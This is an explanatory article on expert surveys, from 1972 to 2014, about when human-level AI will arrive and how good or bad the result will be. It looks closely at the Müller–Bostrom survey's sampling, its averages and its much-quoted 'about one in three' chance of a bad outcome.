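# Surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI and its risks, 2014–2017

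## Forecast surveys and the polls taken before 2012

Since the early 1970s, pollsters have asked AI researchers when they expect machines to match human abilities and, less often, whether they expect the result to be good or bad. The answers became politically important in the mid-2010s, when people publicly argued over whether advanced AI might endanger humanity. By 2016, both those who feared it might and those who thought the fear foolish were claiming that the experts agreed with them.

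Three surveys supplied most of the figures in that argument. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported 170 replies in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence a single question about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses humans in practically every field. Also in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two large machine learning conferences and received 352 responses.

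Two of these surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) differently. Müller and Bostrom define it as a machine that equals or outdoes a typical person in most human professions. Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### How to read a forecast

A researcher usually assigns different probabilities to human-level AI arriving by different dates. She may think it very unlikely by 2030, as likely as not by 2045 and nearly certain by 2100. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a curve that starts low and rises. The curve never falls, because each point gives the chance that human-level AI has arrived by that date. It can level off below 100% if she thinks human-level AI may never arrive.

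Nobody draws a whole curve in a questionnaire, so the pollster asks for a few points on it, in one of two ways:

- In a fixed-probabilities question the pollster gives the probability and the respondent supplies the year. By what year is there a 10% chance, a 50% chance, a 90% chance?
- In a fixed-years question the pollster gives the date and the respondent supplies the probability. How likely is it within 10 years, or 20, or 50?

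Grace and colleagues gave half their sample one form of the question and half the other, because respondents without a settled probability curve in mind may give answers that imply a different curve under each form. An analyst can also estimate the rest of a respondent's curve from three points. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did this in *Forecasting Transformative AI* using gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and can stretch far to the right. They chose the curve closest to each respondent's answers.

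The choice of average matters a great deal when combining the answers. Suppose five researchers give 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2500 as the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median (the middle answer) is 2045, but the mean (the sum divided by five) is 2134, more than seventy years from the nearest answer. If the last researcher had answered 4000 instead of 2500, the mean would have risen to 2434 and the median would not have changed.

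Outliers of this kind tend to make the mean forecast later than the median, often by decades, because a forecast can be arbitrarily far in the future but can't be in the past. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked conference attendees how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of a broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106.

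Most reports lead with the median for this reason, but it doesn't show the spread. The median would also be 2045 if all five researchers had said 2045. It is also easy to misread. A median of 2045 for the 50% year means that about half the respondents put their own even-odds date earlier and about half put it later. A respondent who answers "never" has no year to contribute to a mean, and leaving her out makes the group look more confident than it is. If the analyst counts her answer as later than any date, the median of the invented group moves from 2045 to a point between 2045 and 2060.

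These results describe only the people who answered. The response rate is the share of those invited who did so, and a low one raises the risk of non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer think differently from those who don't. If a pollster writes to 100 researchers and 60 of them delete the message because they find the subject silly, the other 40 will seem more convinced than the field is. A low response rate does not prove that this has happened, since ten people can be typical of a hundred, but the replies alone cannot show whether it has.

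Forecasts also vary with who is surveyed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled people at three conferences and found that those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at two general AI and machine learning conferences.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published the oldest known poll in his 1973 *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show "intelligence at adult human level", for the field to produce industrial spin-off, and for it to contribute to the study of the brain and benefit from it.

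Michie gave almost no details of his method. *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, left open whether he had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found from the archives that the questionnaire was Michie's own. He had used it in June 1972 at a meeting of ten men at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, with one copy for the first day and another for the last, and later sent it to the larger group.

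Michie showed the timing results only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom reprinted them as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to 62%, and Müller and Bostrom did not explain the missing 38%. Oscar Firschein and colleagues printed what appears to be the same poll as a table in 1973, and Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took his percentages from that table.

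| Years until adult human level | As Müller and Bostrom print it | The same figures read as people, out of 62 | As Muehlhauser gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 18% | 29% | 27% |
| 50 | 19% | 31% | 32% |
| More than 50 | 25% | 40% | 42% |
| Total | 62% | 100% | 101% (rounding) |

The reprinted "percentages" are most likely head counts. Read that way, they come within two points of the 1973 table on every row, and their total of 62 is plausible if a few of the 67 people polled skipped the question. The share of respondents who expected human-level machines within fifty years would then be about 60%, rather than the 37% suggested by reading the figures as percentages, and the median answer would be fifty years, or 2022.

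Gruetzemacher and colleagues make a smaller error in describing the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London. Michie's article grew out of lectures there, but he does not say that he surveyed the audience.

In 1972, Michie also asked the computer scientists about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. He reported that about half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming". These answers are hard to interpret further, because the article does not give the number who replied and a "substantial" risk could be 5% to one person and 40% to another. Most respondents also expected success in the field to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it atrophy, which is compatible with seeing a serious chance of a terrible outcome.

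Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, and that for the present one could only record samples of opinion and sort out lines of enquiry for later study.

### From Dartmouth to Oxford, 2006 to 2011

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. In 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the 50th anniversary of the workshop there that gave the field its name. The audience included the surviving participants of that workshop, a group of graduate students with American defence research funding and a few theoreticians. They voted on multiple-choice questions using a wireless device. The organisers never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the questions.

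| What the audience had to date | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% | 41% | 41% | 123 |
| Enough understanding of the brain's basic operations to create a machine simulation of thought | 49% | 29% | 21% | 89 |
| Enough understanding of the brain's architecture to do the same | 46% | 40% | 14% | 110 |

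People came to remember the top row, in which 82% of those voting said "more than 50 years" or "never" (81.3% before the two shares are rounded). This is the most sceptical result in any of the early polls, but the question was very demanding. Its wording follows the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence, so anyone who thought that even one feature could not be simulated had reason to vote "never".

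On the questions about understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought, nearly half the voters gave a date within fifty years, and the share answering "never" was lower, at between a seventh and a fifth. The answers are not directly comparable, because people can understand how to build something long before anyone builds it, and because different numbers of people voted on each question. Still, anyone who cites the 82% as the view of the field in 2006 is relying on one of several questions.

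Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran the next poll at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label used by the minority of researchers who pursue human-level AI directly. Twenty-one people filled in a paper form that was not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. Baum and his co-authors used several tests of human-level AI instead of one definition. According to Müller and Bostrom, the 50% dates were 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, gives 2020 and 2075 as the group's 10% and 90% dates to go with the 50% date of 2040.

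Those dates come from people attending a conference on building such machines, and the finding about conference audiences in 2018 is a good reason to expect the dates to be early. Because the group was small, Baum and his co-authors could send follow-up questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that 18 of the 21 replied, which allowed some discussion of how AGI might affect the world.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran another survey, this time anonymously, at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. They received 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. They used a fixed-probabilities question, asking by what year respondents would assign a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance to human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.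 Müller and Bostrom found this audience a bit more guarded than the one in 2009, although many of the same people were in both.

Under this condition, a respondent who thinks war or disaster may well stop research has to set that belief aside, so her unconditional forecast would be later than the date she gives.

### Always twenty years away?

People have long complained that human-level AI is always a couple of decades away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a collection of published predictions and found that many placed it some 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Müller and Bostrom accepted the point before they sent out their own questionnaire, writing that such predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. If that is right, a forecast depends on when it is made and provides very little information about AI itself.

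Individual forecasts fit this pattern. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote early on about machines that design better machines, guessed in 1962 that these events would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

But the polls fit less well. The median respondent in 1972 said fifty years, and only one person chose ten years or fewer. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015), who later led the 2016 survey, pointed out that almost all later surveys gave shorter estimates, of thirty to forty years. She added that the 1972 form had only five options, so some people who would have said thirty-five may have rounded up to fifty. Even thirty-five years is far from twenty, and the answers from the audience at AI@50 were further still.

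The collected predictions are also an unusual sample. They are public statements, and people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to announce a date for it. Grace counted only eleven predictions from before 1980 besides Michie's poll, which covered several times as many people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He thought searching other social networks, such as the machine learning community, might have turned up a fairly different set.

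The clustering is therefore better evidence about people who volunteer predictions than about researchers who answer when asked. This is a reason to use polls, but it doesn't show that the polled dates are accurate. The early polls are also hard to compare with one another, because Michie and the organisers at AI@50 collected single dates without probabilities, and each poll used a different standard for human-level AI.

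### What the early polls left undone

Before 2012, nobody had surveyed a large sample of mainstream AI researchers. The 2009 and 2011 polls had a total of 56 replies, probably with some people in both, and the AI@50 poll was a vote in a conference hall. There was even less data on harm. Michie's question about takeover offered three one-word answers, and the follow-up to the 2009 poll reached 18 people. None of these polls produced a probability of disaster that anyone could fairly quote as the field's opinion.

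Müller and Bostrom said they ran a new survey partly because earlier polls had small samples and covered a narrow range of groups. They also wanted to see whether opinion changed over time, so they kept their question about dates close to the one Sandberg and Bostrom used in 2011.

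## The Müller–Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

From November 2012 into the spring of 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in a short online questionnaire on the future of AI. They asked when machines would match people at most kinds of work, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. People on both sides of the public debate later quoted the answers, especially an "about one in three" chance of a bad outcome, but those figures depend heavily on who replied.

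### The four groups

The survey began in November 2012 with the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the speakers as a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others such as cognitive scientists. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as theory-minded and often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. About fifteen of the 88 had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and a number of them didn't reply to the survey.

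In December 2012, Müller and Bostrom invited the 111 participants of two Oxford conferences on AGI to take their poll. They had organised one conference, on the impacts and risks of AGI, and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meeting and ran it about ten days later. Most of these participants did technical work.

In April 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), a professional body of about 250 members that admits only published researchers. They could not get individual addresses, so they used the association's mailing list and could not tell which members had answered.

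Müller and Bostrom drew the last group, the TOP100, from the most cited authors in AI listed in May 2013 by Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications. They removed those who had died, added names to bring the list back to 100, and searched the web for email addresses. Its members were senior, older than the average academic and often based in the United States.

Müller and Bostrom sent a reminder to people who had not replied within ten days, and a final reminder ten days later. For the Greek association, they sent the reminders to the whole mailing list.

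| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of all invitations | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

The AGI participants were a fifth of the people invited but supplied 42% of the replies, while the Greek researchers were nearly half of those invited and supplied 15%. According to Müller and Bostrom, response rates differed because people who had attended their conferences knew them, while most of the others had probably never heard of them. Differences in interest in the subject would produce the same pattern, and the response rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

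The number of people who replied is also somewhat lower than 170, because Müller and Bostrom sent one invitation to anyone who belonged to two groups and counted the answer in both. They do not say how often this happened. The home discipline was computer science in 107 of the 170 replies, philosophy in 20, and psychology or cognitive science in 14.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought this was a poor sample of the field. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from a conference whose participants might be predisposed to expect human-level AI early. He put the same question about dates to a larger sample of AI and robotics researchers, and they gave later dates. Muehlhauser also preferred the TOP100 to the rest. He thought it was the only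 sample in any poll he knew of that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not full of enthusiasts for human-level AI, and had been chosen by an objective criterion.

### A new term and four questions

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for this questionnaire. They expected "human-level intelligence" to put some researchers off, and thought existing terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They therefore defined HLMI by ability, as machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, but eventually agreed to answer.

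The word "most" caused more trouble, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said whether they meant most existing professions or the professions in which most people work. A few common occupations employ a large share of workers, so a machine could meet one of these standards long before the other.

Respondents noticed other gaps, and Müller and Bostrom published their remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent observed that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it is split into hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher". This person thought machines might already have reached it on a loose enough reading. J. Mark Bishop could imagine different machines reaching human level in different, tightly specified fields, but not one machine doing so in all of them at once, so he said he had to answer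 "never". Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist, expected the whole range of professions to have changed completely by the time anyone built such a machine.

The definition does not mention cost or training either. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter version to show what a precise forecast would need. It requires a machine to match the median-skilled worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Without such limits, one respondent may have estimated when a laboratory could demonstrate such a machine, and another when firms could afford one.

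Müller and Bostrom asked four questions about AI:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Respondents could tick any number of 17 options.
2. By what year would they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI exists, assuming that science continues without major negative disruption? They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".
3. Assuming that HLMI exists at some point, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of it, and within 30 years?
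4. Assuming that HLMI exists at some point, how good or bad would its overall long-run impact on humanity be? Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes.

The question about research approaches was mainly meant to make respondents consider what HLMI would take before they gave a date. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental faculties in one system) and algorithms from neuroscience (42% each). Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, on which the later advances in deep learning relied, came next, with 35% to 40% each. The groups differed sharply on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), which was chosen by 46% of the AGI participants and nobody in the TOP100. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches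 people chose and the dates they gave.

About thirty respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two answered "never" when asked for the year in which HLMI would be 10% likely. Most of the thirty must either have left the dates blank or not have meant that HLMI was impossible, perhaps only that no single method would be enough.

### The dates

| Group | 10% chance: median (mean) | 50% chance: median (mean) | 90% chance: median (mean) |
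|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

The overall median date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2040, and the mean is 2081. A few very late answers pull the mean later in every cell, and respondents could choose years as late as 5000. The Greek group had only 26 respondents, so one person choosing 5000 instead of 2093 for the 90% date would have raised the group's mean by 112 years.

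Whether the TOP100 or the AGI participants look more cautious depends on which average is used. The TOP100's median date for even odds was ten years later than the AGI participants', but its mean date was a year earlier, at 2072 against 2073. Some AGI participants gave very late dates, which raised that group's mean.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both averages. Two respondents (1.2%) answered "never" at the 10% mark, 7 (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. Those who answered "never" at 90% did not necessarily think HLMI impossible; they could have thought it 80% likely to arrive eventually. The seven who answered "never" at 50% put the chance of its ever arriving below 50%.

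Counting the "never" answers as later than any date hardly changes the median for even odds. If everyone gave either a year or "never", 163 people gave a year, and adding the other seven at the far end shifts the median by three or four places. For 90% odds, 142 people gave a year, and the median shifts by fourteen places, from 2075 to the year by which about 60% of the dated answers fall. The published median of 2075 is therefore too early for the whole group, although the table doesn't show by how many years.

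The abstract gives the date for a one in two chance as "around 2040-2050", although the overall median is 2040. Müller and Bostrom do not explain the range, but it matches the medians of the four groups: 2040 for the AGI participants, 2048 for PT-AI, and 2050 for both EETN and the TOP100. Many individual answers fall outside this range. The standard deviation of the 50% date, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 153 years across all respondents and 110 years within the TOP100.

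The groups' medians were close together, but individuals disagreed by decades. This spread makes it hard to defend Müller and Bostrom's statement, in the abstract of the short 2014 version, that the results show "an agreement among experts" that AI will probably reach overall human ability around 2040–2050.

Another error appears in the later summary by AI Impacts, where the figures for all respondents (2022, 2040 and 2075) were copied as the TOP100 dates. The median date for even odds among these most cited researchers was ten years later than in the full sample.

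Evidence from outside the survey supports Walsh's suspicion that AGI researchers expect early dates. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median of the individual predictions published since 2000 is 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for people in the rest of AI. AI Impacts notes that this gap could arise even if nobody's judgement were biased. If forecasts vary at random and only the most optimistic people enter a field, they will be too optimistic as a group. The gap might also arise because AGI researchers know more about the problem.

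Still, the AGI participants change the dates only modestly. Without them, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI would be somewhere near the other groups' 2048 to 2050, rather than the published 2040. A difference of eight to ten years would probably not reassure anyone who found 2040 alarmingly soon.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom next asked how quickly machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. They called this stage superintelligence, but it is a lower bar than the usual meaning of that word. Bostrom's own definition requires machines to greatly surpass every human in virtually all domains.

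| Group | Median probability within 2 years of HLMI | Median probability within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

Few respondents expected a sudden jump. Opinions on the thirty-year period differed much more. The AGI participants raised the overall median to 75%, which is higher than the median of every other group. The overall mean was only 62%, because some respondents gave very low probabilities, and an answer can lie much further below 75% than above it.

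Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect systems to reach superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This fairly describes the overall median but not the TOP100, whose median respondent thought superintelligence in that time was as likely as not.

Müller and Bostrom go further and call superintelligence likely "in a few decades". A hypothetical respondent who gave the overall median answers would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. If the 75% applies whenever HLMI arrives, these answers imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. Using the median 90% date for HLMI, 2075, gives at least 67.5% by 2105. The TOP100 medians give at least 25% by 2080 and 45% by 2100. These are minimums because HLMI could arrive later than the date used and superintelligence could still follow within a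 year or two. The answers make superintelligence likely within about a century, but "a few decades" is a generous reading of them, particularly for the most cited researchers.

### What "about one in three" means

The most quoted result comes from the question about impact. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to each outcome. Some row totals differ from 100% by one percentage point because of rounding.

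| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Both bad outcomes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom added the 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for "extremely bad" and described the total, 31%, in their abstract as a chance of about one in three.

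The 31% is the mean probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share of respondents who predicted one. The mean would be the same if all 170 respondents had answered 31%, or if 53 had been certain of a bad outcome and the other 117 had ruled it out. The real answers lie somewhere between these extremes, but the mean does not show where. In a group as small as the TOP100, a couple of people can account for most of the average. If two of its 29 members had put all their points on existential catastrophe and the others had put about 1% there, the group's average would have been the 8% in the table.

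The figure is also conditional, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. A person's overall estimate of harm also depends on how likely she thinks that is. If she sees a 60% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI and a 30% chance that it turns out badly if they do, her overall probability of a bad outcome from it is 18%.

In the abstract, the one-in-three figure follows a sentence about superintelligence and refers to "this development". The heading above the results also refers to the impact of superintelligence, but the survey question was about HLMI. Some respondents no doubt had superintelligence in mind, but anyone who expected HLMI to stay near human level for a century answered the same question.

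More than half of the 31% is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which the form did not define, and the rest covers any other outcome that leaves humanity worse off on balance. In the remarks that PT-AI published, two respondents worried about how people would share the wealth once machines replaced human labour. Bill Hibbard thought the main danger was that AI would let a small group of people dominate the rest. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that the question assumed a single impact on humanity, although people judge good and bad differently, and that it gave no baseline for comparison. A respondent who expected terrible wars without HLMI and slightly less terrible ones with it could reasonably have answered either "good" or "bad".

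The survey's results page on the PT-AI website gives different averages for the same question: 26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19%. These add up to 110%, but they should total 100% if every respondent's answers did. One possible cause is that each average included only the people who filled in that box, leaving out blanks that should have counted as zeros. When the averages are scaled to total 100%, the two bad outcomes again come to 31%, so the error doesn't change the headline figure.

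The mix of groups matters much more. Because 115 of the 170 replies came from PT-AI and AGI participants, the overall figure lies close to theirs. The groups' averages can be combined in other ways:

| How the groups are combined | "Bad" or "extremely bad" | "Extremely bad" alone |
|---|---|---|
| By number of replies (as published) | 31% | 17% |
| Each group counts equally | 28% | 14% |
| By number of people invited | 25% | 12% |
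| EETN and TOP100 only | 20% | 7% |

The published figure for "extremely bad" is 18%. The figure here is 17% because it was calculated from group averages that were already rounded. The row for people invited shows what the survey would have found if every group had replied at the same rate and the extra replies had resembled the ones received.

Counting only the EETN and TOP100 respondents lowers the "one in three" to one in five. It also lowers the average probability of an existential catastrophe if HLMI arrives from about one in six to one in fourteen, or 7%. A critic can fairly say that the headline figure overstates how worried technical AI researchers were. Still, 7% is a high figure for people assessing the long-term goal of their own field.

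It is less clear why the groups differ. Müller and Bostrom describe PT-AI and AGI as "theoretical" groups and EETN and TOP100 as "technical" ones. But they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work, so the label doesn't fit that group well. Members of both PT-AI and AGI had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the Oxford meeting included one on the risks of AGI. The difference could come from background, from exposure to arguments about risk or from the interests that brought people to those conferences, and the four group averages aren't enough to tell which.

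Enthusiasm for AGI can't be the whole cause, though. The PT-AI participants were the group most inclined to doubt easy progress, and they gave later dates than the AGI participants at all three probabilities. Yet they gave a bad outcome a 35% chance, almost the same as the AGI participants' 36%. They also gave the two good outcomes the lowest combined probability, 41%, compared with 53% for AGI and about 60% for EETN and the TOP100.

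### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and gave a keynote at the 2011 PT-AI conference, refused to fill in the questionnaire. He called it biased and "a waste of time", and said that people who talked of imminent superintelligence did not understand how all work in AI had failed. Müller and Bostrom feared non-response bias from people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea, and they printed his reply, with his permission, as an example.

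In their letter to the TOP100, Müller and Bostrom asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. They also warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered. The response rate was 31% overall and 29% among the TOP100. Although they had coined a neutral term to avoid any link with a camp, they told the TOP100, their most sceptical recipients, in the same letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

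After collecting the replies, Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the other direction, and EETN because they had no record of who had replied. Three responded, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100.

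Müller and Bostrom printed the differences between these late answers and each group's averages, from which the dates can be calculated. The two TOP100 members gave very early dates, averaging 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%. The PT-AI participant gave 2031 for 10%. For 50%, the printed differences are inconsistent, with one implying 2083 and the other 2103, but both dates are decades later than the group's median of 2048.

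They warned that the sample was very small, but concluded from it that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That is accurate, but three answers could hardly have supported or refuted the worry. Even if 70% of the TOP100 non-respondents would have given later dates than those who replied, two picked at random would both give earlier dates about one time in eleven. These two were also not a random pick, because 15 of the 17 people approached ignored the personal appeal too, probably including anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire.

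Most of those surveyed did not respond, and their answers could have shifted the results a long way. About half of the 29 TOP100 respondents gave 2050 or earlier for even odds. If only a quarter of the other 71 agreed with them, the share among all 100 would be about a third, and the median would be later than 2050. The "never" answers may be another sign that sceptics are missing. Only 4.1% answered "never" for even odds, which is strikingly low compared with the 41% who voted "never" at AI@50, even though that vote was on a much more demanding standard than HLMI.

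Müller and Bostrom reported no check on non-respondents for the question about harm, since they compared the three late answers only on dates. Non-response could have biased the harm results in either direction. Sceptics who thought HLMI a fantasy might have given catastrophe a low probability, but the PT-AI figures show that people who doubt progress can also be pessimistic about its result.

Dreyfus also complained that the way the questionnaire was formulated was biased, an objection that a better response rate would not have answered. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist who did take part, made a similar point in the comments that PT-AI collected. He wrote that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believe HLMI is possible, and that the questions on superintelligence and impact made non-believers assume something they rejected. He doubted that anyone could interpret their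 answers. Conditional questions are legitimate in principle, since people can say what would follow from something they don't expect. But someone who thinks HLMI is incoherent has no settled view of its effects and may answer almost at random, and those answers count as much in the averages as considered ones.

### How Müller and Bostrom read their results

Several respondents doubted they had any knowledge to report. Pfeifer found it extremely hard to give answers that went "beyond mere guessing". Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, considered the "unknown unknowns" the most important factor in judging when HLMI might come. Another respondent wrote that assigning probabilities to dates had become harder in light of Stuart Armstrong's recent work.

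Muehlhauser described how such guesses could look like a consensus. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say between 10 and 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident. When Müller and Bostrom asked, each group's median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was between about 27 and 38 years away. This fits Muehlhauser's account well, but it also fits the view that the researchers knew something. Muehlhauser still thought the answers carried some information, since the experts might have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not.

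Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they advised readers to treat the results with some caution. They published the raw data so that others could draw their own conclusions, and suggested repeating the questionnaire later.

Müller and Bostrom argued that if experts think superintelligence is likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, that is reason enough to study its impact before it is too late. They also made a more modest argument that does not rely on any of the 170 replies. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

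## How both sides used the Müller–Bostrom figures, 2014–2016

The argument with which Müller and Bostrom closed their paper, that the experts' answers were reason enough to study superintelligence, needs four premises:

1. Experts think superintelligence will probably arrive within a few decades.
2. Experts think it could well be bad for humanity.
3. The opinions of experts are worth something as evidence on both points.
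4. Research begun soon could improve the outcome, while research begun later might come too late.

The survey measured what experts think. It cannot show whether they are right or whether early research would help. A critic could therefore accept every figure in the paper and still reject the conclusion, for example by arguing that nobody can usefully study machines whose design is unknown.

Müller and Bostrom's more modest argument does not need the first three premises, because it relies only on there being no compelling reason to expect progress to stop or the result to be good. The lack of a reason to expect a good result is not a reason to expect a bad one, and people could point to the same lack for many inventions. The argument is still reasonable because it concludes only that somebody should look into the matter. Most people who quoted the survey over the next two years wanted it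 to support a stronger conclusion.

### Three pages in *Superintelligence*

The figures reached a wide audience through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a best-seller according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom gave the survey about three pages at the end of his first chapter. He printed the median dates for each group and warned that the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He thought the dates agreed with other surveys and with published interviews. His example was Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Nilsson was answering a slightly different question, about AI that could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people.

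Bostrom thought the survey's medians put too little probability on late arrival. He considered a 10% chance of HLMI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, too low. A reader in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of a large group of experts. Bostrom's reasons were that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their own field, and that they more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work robustly in the real world. In an endnote he added that forecasters in many domains are overconfident and should widen their ranges. The "never" answers, which the published medians leave out, also support his view.

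Bostrom thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after HLMI than his respondents did. He also gave more probability than they did to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Bostrom's chart of the answers about impact used medians, rescaled to total 100%. He put two of the means for existential catastrophe in an endnote, 7.6% among the TOP100 and 17.2% among all respondents. The second figure is slightly lower than the 18% in the paper and closer to the 17% that the group averages imply. He noted that the means differed significantly from the medians, so the chart and the paper could give readers quite different impressions of the same answers.

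Bostrom drew only a "weak conclusion" from this evidence. He thought it reasonable to believe that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later, and that the results might range from extremely good to human extinction. In the preface he wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with precision. He thought it "somewhat likely" to happen this century.

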